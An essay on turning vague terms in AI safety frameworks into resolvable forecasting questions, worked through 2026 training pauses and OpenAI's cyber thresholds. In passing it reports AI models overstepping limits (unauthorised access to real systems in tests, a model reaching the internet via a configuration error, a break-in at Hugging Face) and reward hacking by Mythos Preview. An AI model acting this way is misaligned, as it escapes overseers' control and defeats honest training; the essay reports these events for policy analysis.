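# Turning vague AI safety policy terms into questions that outside observers can settle

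## Why policy terms are hard to settle from outside

To operationalise a term is to replace a vague word with a test that different people can apply with the same result. AI policy needs a lot of this work because many safety rules written by companies and legislators require a developer to take some precaution if its model can do some dangerous thing. That condition often depends on a word such as "critical" or "meaningful", and the company that built the model holds most of the evidence on whether the model meets it.

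The best-known rules of this kind are in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models say which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Companies began to publish them in 2023, and sixteen developers promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the evidence by an international group of experts, calls the promises in these frameworks "if-then commitments". The "if" is a capability threshold, a described level of ability, such as being able to "meaningfully assist novices" in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer that finds this ability in a model has committed to tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

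OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open new ones. A few developers, including xAI, have tied thresholds to benchmark scores, but frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has legally required large AI companies to publish these frameworks and follow them. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, but each company still chooses its own thresholds and how to word them. A dispute over what a word in a company's framework means can therefore become a dispute over whether the company broke the law.

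*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied it, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The watchdog, the journalist and possibly a regulator all wanted to know whether OpenAI had followed its framework, but as outside observers they had to judge from evidence available outside the company. Auditors are little better placed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and audits are not standardised.

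Forecasters have the same need, but they must also fix the rule in advance. The writer of a forecasting question asks for the probability that an event will happen by some date, and attaches resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. A resolver (a person, panel, institution or program) later applies the rule, and the platform scores the forecasts. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) observed in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that research on forecasting is in effect limited to events defined well enough to say clearly whether they occurred. A regulator can write to a company about an unclear word, but forecasters who find one three years after the question opened can only argue about what it means.

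### Four defects

A policy term can fail an outside observer in four ways, which need different repairs.

A policy term is ambiguous when it has two separate meanings. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about a clause on safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project read the clause as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI read it as requiring them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which OpenAI believed the model lacked. The same model breaks the rule on the first reading and complies on the second. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and disagreed that it was.

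A vague term has one meaning but no sharp boundary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, defines High cyber capability partly as "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". A large bank's network with a security team on duty clearly qualifies as reasonably hardened and a forgotten home server clearly doesn't, but most computers are somewhere in between, and the definition doesn't specify how hardened a target must be. Vagueness can be honest when a developer doesn't know where the danger starts, since an invented number would only look more rigorous. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy in which the company admitted that the exact threshold and safeguards for one group of worrying capabilities "are not clear at present" and left them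 to a later edition. Until that edition arrives, outsiders have nothing to check the model against.

A rule is underspecified when it omits a case that later turns up. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that the thresholds in industry frameworks often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. Suppose a model can break into a well-defended network when a professional steers it but not when a beginner does. Every word in the rule may be clear, but the rule still doesn't determine whether this model has crossed the threshold, because its drafters didn't specify the user's skill level.

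Even a precisely worded term can be unobservable if the evidence needed to settle it is private. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on capability based largely on perplexity, a number that measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Perplexity is more precise than a word such as "reasonably", but the figures OpenAI published came from its own internal code and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account that draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Rewording the limits would not solve this problem, because outside observers would still need access to the private evidence or a different source of evidence.

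Policy terms tend to have several defects at once. Accepting OpenAI's reading of the disputed clause removes the ambiguity, but the argument then moves to whether GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy, and "extended periods" is vague. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust evaluation for this ability and had relied on proxy tests, which its spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work. Outsiders can look up the benchmarks but cannot inspect the expert judgement. The policy text may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who judges compliance has to specify which edition they are using.

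### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters have a quick check for bad wording: they imagine a clairvoyant who can see every future fact, and consider whether she could answer the question straight away or would first have to ask what it meant. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who submit research questions, credits this "Clairvoyance Test" to the psychologist Philip Tetlock and gives an example of an AI question that does poorly on it: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even if the clairvoyant can see every computation the system will ever perform, she can't answer, because nobody has told her how to tell one goal from another or what counts as supplying a goal.

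The guide also shows how to repair a vague question. The original asks whether advances in AI could lead to risks of very bad outcomes, and the guide's writer rated it 3 out of 10 for how operationalised it was. "Could" might mean a chance of 10%, or of 0.1%, or only that someone can imagine it happening. The rewritten question is about a catastrophic loss before the year 2100, defined as the death of at least 10% of the human population within any five-year period. The clairvoyant can check whether that threshold is met by counting deaths. Decision analysts, who call this device the clarity test, add the restriction that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge of everything measurable but no judgement. She can report each defence on a target network, but she cannot decide whether the network is "reasonably" hardened.

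The clairvoyant test catches ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification, but not unobservability, because the clairvoyant can see private information. Suppose someone asks whether any OpenAI model, released or not, scored a perplexity below a stated value on a stated text file, run with a stated program, before 31 December 2026. The clairvoyant could answer immediately, but a journalist could answer only if OpenAI published the result, and even then would have to take the company's word for it.

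More precise wording can make a question harder for outsiders to settle, because each added detail is another fact someone has to find out. Nuño Sempere, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, needed a definition of "leading lab". A list of names would go out of date, so the definition instead covered any lab that had, within the last two years, performed a training run within two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) of the largest ever at that time. A clairvoyant could apply this definition without further clarification. But in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Sempere noted that it depends on good records of the size of the largest training runs, which might not exist in future. A question meant for outsiders therefore needs a second check, which is to identify where someone without access to the company will find the answer when the question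 is due to be settled.

### Declarations and facts

When the evidence about a model is private, people often write questions about what the company says instead. Suppose a company called Larkfield has a framework with a "Level 3" for models that can break into a specified test network without human help. "Will a Larkfield model be able to do this by the end of 2027?" is a fact question, which is about whether the condition is met, whatever anyone has said. "Will Larkfield announce by the end of 2027 that one of its models has reached Level 3?" is a declaration question, which is about whether a named body has said so. Anyone with a news archive can settle the second question.

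Larkfield might announce Level 3 as a precaution after inconclusive tests, even if it has no model at that level. It might also have such a model and not announce it, either because it never ran the test or because it kept the result quiet. A forecaster who puts 60% on the announcement is therefore partly predicting what Larkfield's lawyers will let it disclose.

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) recounts a prediction market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it on grounds of national security, so the market resolved no. Gil does not think the rule was foolish, because the department's statements usually track launches and the forecasts were still useful to people who wanted to know about the missile. That defence is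 weaker for AI thresholds, because a company that declares a threshold crossed commits itself to costly safeguards. It therefore has a stake in the answer that the department did not have in the missile market.

It can be unclear even whether a company has declared that a model reached a threshold. At the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI wrote in the system card, "We do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold", and was treating the model as High because it could not rule that level out. Altman's post suggests that OpenAI has declared that the model reached High, but the system card suggests that it hasn't. Neither settles whether the model really had the ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a statement of 1 September 2026 about a later model,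 is much firmer: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". That would settle most questions about whether OpenAI has declared that Astra reached Critical. It is also strong evidence that Astra did reach it, though it comes from an interested party.

### What AI forecasters tried

AI forecasters faced these problems well before any company published a framework. In 2019 a small organisation called Parallel released *The AI Forecasting Dictionary*, a free set of shared definitions. Question writers had each been defining the same terms from scratch, which was slow, and forecasters had to learn a new reading of "human-level" or "automated" every time. With the dictionary, a writer could tag a question with the edition it used, so that later improvements to a definition would not change what earlier forecasters had answered.

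The work was harder than it looked. One entry counted a job as automatable if a machine could outperform the median-skilled employee, "with 6 months of training or less", at no more than 10,000 times the cost. It is unclear whether the six months apply to the machine or the employee. The project also seems to have stalled. Parallel's site lists version 0.3.0, its launch edition, as the latest release, but shows sample questions tagged for versions 1.0.4 and 2.

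A larger attempt followed in 2023, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a long list of questions to better understand where AI was going. Sempere published it on his website as *AI safety forecasting questions*. The list sorts its most important questions by possible use, such as entering them in a forecasting tournament or giving them to researchers. The label "UF" marks questions that have the form of a forecasting question but "might be unresolvable or too difficult to resolve". At least seven of the top-priority questions on the speed of AI progress have this label.

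The questions are hard to settle for different reasons. One is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The notes give two reasons this is hard: China's mixed economy blurs what counts as government money, and China probably won't disclose the figure. The first is a problem with the definition, and the second is that outsiders can't observe the answer. Another question is how large the risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover is from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's. The notes call this more of a modelling question, since a judge would not necessarily know more than the forecasters did. For many other questions, the list resorts to a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best estimate when the time came.

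The notes also acknowledge that the line between tournament questions and unresolvable ones is "fairly arbitrary". Metaculus, a forecasting platform that favors explicit, rigorous rules, would accept fewer questions, and Manifold, a prediction market with looser standards, would accept more. That seems right, and it matters for policy terms too, because whether outsiders can settle a question depends partly on how much work and discretion they will allow the resolver. Questions that use the list's definition of automated labour, for instance, might each need a small research project to resolve.

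Sempere was not hopeful in the companion essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. His colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five different operationalisations of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). One can leave such a term loose and accept that forecasters mean slightly different things by it, or spend a great deal of effort defining it precisely. Sempere thought neither option was great. He also remarked that forecasting projects tend to end when the main person behind them moves on. Neither he nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published a follow-up on what became of the list.

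Later work put more effort into choosing the questions. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, began with interviews with 21 AI specialists and three "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good forecasting records. The team drew 75 questions from these interviews and estimated how much the answer to each would tell people about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Even when a question scores high, somebody still has to write a rule that outsiders can use to settle it.

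## Writing the resolution rule step by step

A complete resolution rule specifies ten things: the actor, the act, the degree (how much of the act counts), the comparison (longer or more than what), the evidence, the named source of that evidence, the dates, the version of any document involved, the edge cases, and the default outcome if nobody can tell what happened. Writers often leave several unspecified without noticing, because a gap becomes obvious only when an awkward case comes up.

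The question "Will a leading AI developer pause development on safety grounds?" leaves nearly all of them open. Suppose a forecaster had published it on 1 January 2026 to cover that calendar year. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had between them paused about a dozen things for safety or security reasons, and the question would still have had no clear answer.

### Actor and act

"Leading" is easy to define for a question that covers a single year, because a list of names is unlikely to go out of date in that time. The writer can use "OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind". Sempere's definition, based on the size of the training run, suits a question that covers decades. The writer also has to decide whose choice counts. If a court ordered OpenAI to halt a training run on safety grounds, development would stop even though the developer had not chosen to pause.

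"Pause development" is harder because development covers several activities. It includes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. It arguably also includes testing, internal use and release. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. That summer, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes a pause of several weeks in "higher-risk RL environments", the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.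 In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

Observers disagreed about whether any of this was a pause in development. The day after OpenAI's August announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some work but that "neither is stopping." Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's decision as the first time the company had "paused aspects of AI development" over safety. Amodei did not call his own delay a pause, and the essay announcing it called "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over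 safety concerns*. Yet a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026) that quotes the same announcement is titled *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A resolver who thinks the question requires a pause in all development would answer no for 2026, while one who accepts a pause in any part of it would have answered yes by the summer.

A second draft names the companies and the activity: "Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind stop training a frontier model for safety reasons in 2026?" OpenAI's August and September stoppages both count under this wording. Anthropic's six-week delay was longer than either, but it does not count because pretraining had not begun. The question therefore also has to cover postponed training.

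The rule also has to cover partial stops. Anthropic paused some RL environments but not others, and later wrote that "the majority of RL has resumed". That could mean that most of its RL had stopped and then restarted, or only that most of the RL it had paused had restarted.

### Degree and comparison

A third draft adds a minimum length. The company must stop, or postpone the start of, pretraining or RL training of a frontier model "for at least 14 days". OpenAI described its August pause as "two-week", so the resolver would have to find out whether it lasted fourteen days or thirteen. Companies tend to report pauses in whole weeks, so a threshold that falls between them, such as 10 days or 25, will produce fewer borderline cases. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's own count of 11 days for the September pause,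 which fails a 14-day threshold but passes a 10-day one.

A postponement is measured against a planned date, and only Anthropic knows when it planned to start pretraining. Nothing suggests that the company exaggerated the six-week delay, but a developer whose new computing cluster arrived late could describe the slip in the same words. The effective delay was also shorter than six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in his notes that continuing smaller-scale research would offset some of the lost time. A question could ask how long the company says it postponed the run, or how much later the finished model arrives than it otherwise would have, but outsiders can look up only the stated delay.

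The phrase "on safety grounds" also involves a comparison, because it implies that the company would have carried on without the safety concern. Nobody can test this, so the rule has to rely on the reason the company gives. Anthropic gave a clear reason for the summer pauses, telling Axios for *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs models. But a rule that required a pause "in response to a safety incident" would exclude the November delay, which Amodei said was not due to any incident. It would also be unclear whether the August pause qualified. That pause followed a July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to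 Hugging Face specifically".

### Evidence, source, dates and version

Almost everything outsiders know about these pauses comes from the companies' own statements. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Any workable version of the pause question must therefore be settled partly by what the company declares.

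Naming the source matters because accounts of the same pause differ. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune on 2 September that Anthropic had "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks". In its own post, Anthropic claims only that it paused the higher-risk RL environments. A resolver working from Fortune would probably answer yes, while one working from the post would hesitate. Accounts also differ on Anthropic's pause in outside testing. Gizmodo reported that the post didn't specify when this pause would end, but Anthropic states in the post that external cyber evaluations have resumed. Perhaps the reporter missed the line, or Anthropic added it later. A careful rule gives the company's own publication priority over news reports and has the resolver save a dated copy.

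The rule needs at least two dates, one for the event and one for the evidence. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. Anyone checking on 15 October would have concluded that the pause had lasted three weeks, but it had ended after 11 days. Late disclosure can also hide a pause entirely. On 14 August Anthropic said that, with its safeguards in place, its most capable models did not require a pause, and Axios wrote that OpenAI had blinked first. Anthropic disclosed its own RL pause on 31 August, so that pause may already have been under way when the Axios headline appeared. A question about events in 2026 should allow some months in 2027 for the evidence to come out.

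The writer also has to decide whether the announced length of a delay counts before that time has passed. Anthropic's delay runs "from November to January", and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by then. If the rule requires six completed weeks, a resolver on 31 December may not be able to tell whether they have elapsed.

If a question includes the phrase "as its safety framework requires", the version of the framework matters. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), it "dialed back that language" in February 2026. A forecaster who answered in January would have been predicting whether Anthropic would keep a promise that it weakened a month later.

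### Edge cases, the default and the full rule

The year also produced several events close to a pause in training:

- In February Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on a model called Mythos Preview, because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks.
- In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month while it repaired them.
- OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after staff saw failures that its tests had missed.
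- In August OpenAI also paused internal work with its Astra model wherever that work did not yet meet new security requirements.
- In November Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to build its successors, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports.

Nobody could have listed all of these in January, but a general requirement that the training itself stop or start late would have excluded most of them.

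The last part is the default outcome. When OpenAI wrote on 18 August that its largest RL run was on hold, it gave no length. If no further information ever came out, the resolver could void the question or answer no. Voiding is more candid about the missing fact, but it throws away everyone's forecasts. For this question "no" seems better, provided that the rule warns forecasters in advance. A full version might then read:

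> Between 1 January and 31 December 2026 (UTC), will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind begin a training pause of at least 10 days, mainly for safety or security reasons? In a training pause, the company stops all pretraining or all RL training of a model that it describes as one of its most capable, or delays the planned start of either. Smaller experiments may continue. Pauses in testing, internal use, public release or individual training environments do not count, nor do stoppages ordered by a court or government. The resolver takes the length and the reason from the company's own publications, and uses Reuters or the Associated Press only where the company has published nothing. An announced minimum length counts unless the company ends the pause early. The resolver considers statements published by 31 March 2027. If none of them establishes such a pause, the answer is no.

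This draft doesn't rely on any company policy, so it doesn't need to specify a document version. The table applies it and the two earlier drafts to five of the 2026 events.

| What the company paused | Stated length | "Stop training" draft | 14-day draft | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: changes to RL environments | About a month | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, disclosed in August: RL training of models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Yes | Borderline | Yes |
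| Anthropic, disclosed in August: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI, September: RL training and internal running of frontier models | 11 days | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, November: start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | No | Yes | Yes |

### Precise questions that miss the point

A question can be poor even if its resolution rule settles every case. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide on the website of Parallel's forecasting dictionary, lists several ways this happens.

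A spurious resolution happens when an event fits a question's wording but not its intention. The guide's example, adapted from a real forecasting tournament, is a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea will cause loss of life. The writer had international conflict in mind, but a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would count. Anthropic's 14-day wait could cause the same problem. It doesn't halt any training runs, but UNN described it as a "14-day pause for new models", so a question that accepted any announced two-week pause would resolve yes.

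A trivial pathway is an uninteresting cause that decides the answer. The guide gives the example of a question meant to track progress in AI, which asked when a program would play the game Angry Birds better than any human. Few people were entering the yearly contest, so the forecast depended on whether anyone with enough money would bother. The training schedule creates a similar problem for the pause question, because a developer between large runs has nothing to stop, even if its staff are alarmed.

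A badly chosen threshold can also spoil a question. Machines may be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before they can do 100%, because of a few obscure occupations that nobody had in mind (the guide suggests underwater basket weaving). The guide recommends choosing values that leave the outcome as uncertain as possible. This works well for comparing forecasters but less well for policy. If serious repairs to a model's safety take six months, a 3% forecast of a six-month pause is more useful to a regulator than a 50% forecast of a ten-day pause. The writer can ask about several pause lengths to serve both purposes.

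A question creates bad incentives when a forecaster's best-scoring answer differs from the honest one. Anyone asked whether the world will end by some date should give the lowest probability the platform allows, because nobody would be left to reward a correct high forecast. A different problem arises when people can influence the outcome. Gil recounts a prediction market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The rule compared the account's total at the start and the end, so deletions lowered the count. During a live stream, someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets. He did, and several traders made over $10,000. AI companies have their own reasons to want a pause on record. OpenAI told reporters that its two weeks were evidence that it was "pacing model development".

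Even without any manipulation, a count of days doesn't directly measure what most people want to know, which is whether the company took long enough to make its models safe. According to Axios, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued in August that pacing has no set length and that a lab should take "enough time" to make its models reasonably safe. A developer could pass the test by stopping for ten days without fixing anything, or fail it despite fixing the fault in eight. Gil calls a question misaligned when its wording fails to match the asker's purpose in this way. One remedy he describes is to ask several precise questions about different proxies. A forecaster could ask how long the pause will last, whether an outside evaluator will confirm the repairs, and whether the next model will show the same failure. The drawback is that forecasters have limited attention, and each question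 on its own seems less important to them.

### Leaving a term open

Lawyers have long debated the same trade-off as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The police can enforce the limit with a radar gun, but it permits 95 km/h in thick fog. The duty forbids that, but drivers can't be sure what a court will consider reasonable. Legislators decide most of what a rule requires when they write it, whereas they leave the meaning of a standard to be decided by whoever applies it later.

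There is a good case for leaving "pause" as a standard. A company that wants credit for pausing can stop for exactly ten days, perhaps while it replaces hardware, but it would find it harder to satisfy a judge who is looking for a serious sacrifice of training time. A judge can also handle cases that no drafter foresaw, such as the 14-day wait. Gil partly accepts this argument. He thinks some ambiguity may be better when a writer can't find precise wording that matches the purpose, as long as a trusted arbiter resolves the question in its intended spirit.

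The difficulty is finding a trusted arbiter and predicting how they will rule. Gil's example is a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. One candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave the food away. The two sides needed an arbiter, who ruled but wasn't certain the ruling was correct.

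Courts make standards more predictable by publishing reasons and following earlier decisions, so the meaning of "reasonable speed" becomes clearer over the years. A forecasting question is decided only once, so it can't build up precedent. A vague threshold in a company's safety framework may be applied many times, but by the company itself. An open term therefore works only if the rule names an independent judge, and even then it is better to let the judge decide only what the text leaves out. The pause rule could add a sentence stating its purpose ("this question asks whether a leading developer gave up training time for safety") and name three people to decide cases that the definitions don't cover. The writer can also look for gaps before the question opens. When Gil wrote in 2021, the prediction market Polymarket was paying bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who found flaws in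 its criteria.

### Which contracts end in dispute

Polymarket has since provided the largest body of evidence on how a contract's drafting relates to later disputes. After the event, someone proposes an outcome, which becomes final unless another person challenges it. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, collected 802,863 resolved contracts that opened between January 2023 and May 2026. They tried to predict disputes using only what was available when each contract opened, such as its subject, wording and named source. Challenge records are available for 529,408 of the contracts, and traders challenged 1,634 of these (0.31%).

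Dispute rates were 0.08% for contracts settled by an automatic price feed, 1.01% for those where the researchers' software could identify no source, and 1.64% for those on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a keyword. But these raw rates reflect a contract's subject as well as its drafting, since bitcoin prices have feeds and political speeches don't. So Mahrous and Di Pietro applied a method that epidemiologists use for rare diseases. They matched each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source, then looked for remaining differences.

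They report the differences as odds ratios, the factors by which the odds of a dispute change. Because disputes are so rare, these are almost the same as changes in risk. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 1.23 times the odds of a dispute (95% interval 1.14 to 1.34), so three extra grades would nearly double the odds. They needed a separate model for the named source because the matching had held the type of source constant. In that model, the odds of a dispute were 4.93 times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for contracts with a mechanical feed.

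Contracts with at least one edge-case clause, such as a provision for postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among contracts with such a clause, fuller coverage went with lower odds (an odds ratio of 0.25). Mahrous and Di Pietro attribute the higher odds to writers adding these clauses when they expect trouble. If so, the clause marks a contract that was already risky, and deleting it would make a dispute more likely. Reading difficulty may also be a sign of existing risk, because complicated subjects tend to need complicated rules, and matching contracts on 40 broad topics won't remove that effect.

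The two researchers say explicitly that none of these figures is causal, and their own analysis of trading volume shows the problem. When they compared contracts within the same event, vague phrases seemed to go with far higher volume. But the phrases came from standard text that appeared almost only on each event's main contract, which attracts the most money anyway. Among contracts of identical structure, the coefficient on vague phrases fell from 6.29 to 0.21, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest field experiments that vary the features of contracts.

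The amount of money traded could also distort the dispute figures. The disputed contracts carried 8.6% of the trading volume among contracts with records, and a trader with a large sum at stake has more reason to challenge even a clear rule. A badly worded contract may go undisputed because hardly anyone traded on it. The sample is also very different from AI policy questions, since about 43% of it is bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall within 15 minutes. It moderately supports naming a source and keeping sentences short, but it doesn't justify leaving out edge cases.

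### Questions that language models write

Drafting and checking rules in this detail is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave news articles and company forecasts to language-model agents that could search the web. The agents proposed questions and wrote resolution criteria. Other agents then rated each question for quality, for ambiguity, and for whether an agent could settle it later. The researchers kept only questions with the top mark on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 of 14,073 drafts.

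The questions covered events up to the end of 2025. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved them, and a fourth, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, handled the 131 questions on which the three disagreed. An expert then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand. Three of those questions needed voiding, and the automatic resolver had got four wrong, including two that it should have voided. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need voiding (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the resolver errs on 4.9% (1.6% to 9.8%). They put the historical rate of voided questions on Metaculus at about 8%.

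The comparison somewhat favors the machine-written questions. They ran for less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for a case the writer missed to occur. Human forecasters who rated another 149 of the machine-written questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. That is about twice the estimated voiding rate, perhaps because a flaw does no harm unless a case that exposes it occurs. The team sorted the questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI.

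In all three voided questions, the named source didn't have the data. A US government shutdown had interrupted the collection of one figure, but in the other two the agents had named sources that did not publish the figure at all. Three separate checks missed this. A human writer can check for this by finding last month's figure at the source before the question opens.

The resolving agents also answered too readily. On their own, the Gemini agents would have voided nothing, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rule allowed that source. On the pause question, such an agent could easily use Fortune's description of Anthropic's pause instead of Anthropic's own. Bosse and colleagues had the most trouble with databases that the agents couldn't search and with events that didn't happen and whose absence nobody would have reported. The Gemini agents got one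 question wrong that asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list; a lack of search results didn't prove that the Treasury hadn't added them. The pause rule's default of "no" has the same weakness, because an unannounced ten-day stop in training would leave the same search results as no stop at all.

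## "Critical" and other named risk levels

Using a named risk level in a question saves the work of writing a rule as long as the one for training pauses, but it makes the question depend on a company's definition. A forecaster who wants to ask about dangerous hacking ability, for example, can ask whether OpenAI will rate a model Critical in cybersecurity. Anything unclear in OpenAI's definition then makes the question unclear too, and the question's meaning can change whenever OpenAI revises the definition.

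### OpenAI's definition, phrase by phrase

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two conditions for Critical cyber capability, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The second is that the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened ..." when given only a general goal.

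Outsiders have the best chance of settling whether an exploit is "functional" and "zero-day". Running it on a test machine shows whether it works, and the software's maker can say whether it already knew about the flaw. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, and rated it Critical. CNA, a Singapore news broadcaster, reported that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, classified them as high severity and began to release fixes, so the evidence doesn't depend only on OpenAI's claims.

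Benchmarks are weaker evidence on this point because they usually contain flaws that are already known. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the test material in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Those flaws were also known, but OpenAI reports that Astra found and used two unknown ones in the process.

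"Without human intervention" has a fairly clear meaning, but outsiders would need the full record of each run to check it. Choosing a target and setting up the machine presumably don't count as intervention, but pointing the model towards a promising piece of code might. OpenAI based its rating of Astra partly on "expert-led assessments" and has not described how much the experts did. *Path to Astra* also paraphrases the condition as "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to meet, since a run in which someone guided every tenth step would satisfy the paraphrase but not the original.

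"Many" has no number attached, and it is unclear what to count. The main findings that OpenAI described in September were in one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, neither of which it named. Two is not many if "systems" means products, but the condition is easy to meet if it means installations, because a popular browser runs on a vast number of computers. The GPT-6 Cyber results are unclear in the same way. They include working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. That is a large number of flaws, but CNA's account still covers only a browser and an operating system.

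"Hardened" is as vague here as "reasonably hardened" is in the definition of High. Dropping "reasonably" presumably sets a higher threshold, but nobody has stated how much higher.

The framework doesn't define "critical systems" either. A power grid's control system would surely qualify, and the framework's description of the risk mentions military and industrial systems, but it's less clear whether a browser would count. OpenAI's paraphrase avoids this problem by referring only to "many well-protected systems", though the same post gives the two conditions in full further down. Security engineers also use "critical" as a severity rating for individual flaws. When CNA reports that OpenAI disclosed 304 "critical Linux findings", the word describes the flaws, not the model that found them.

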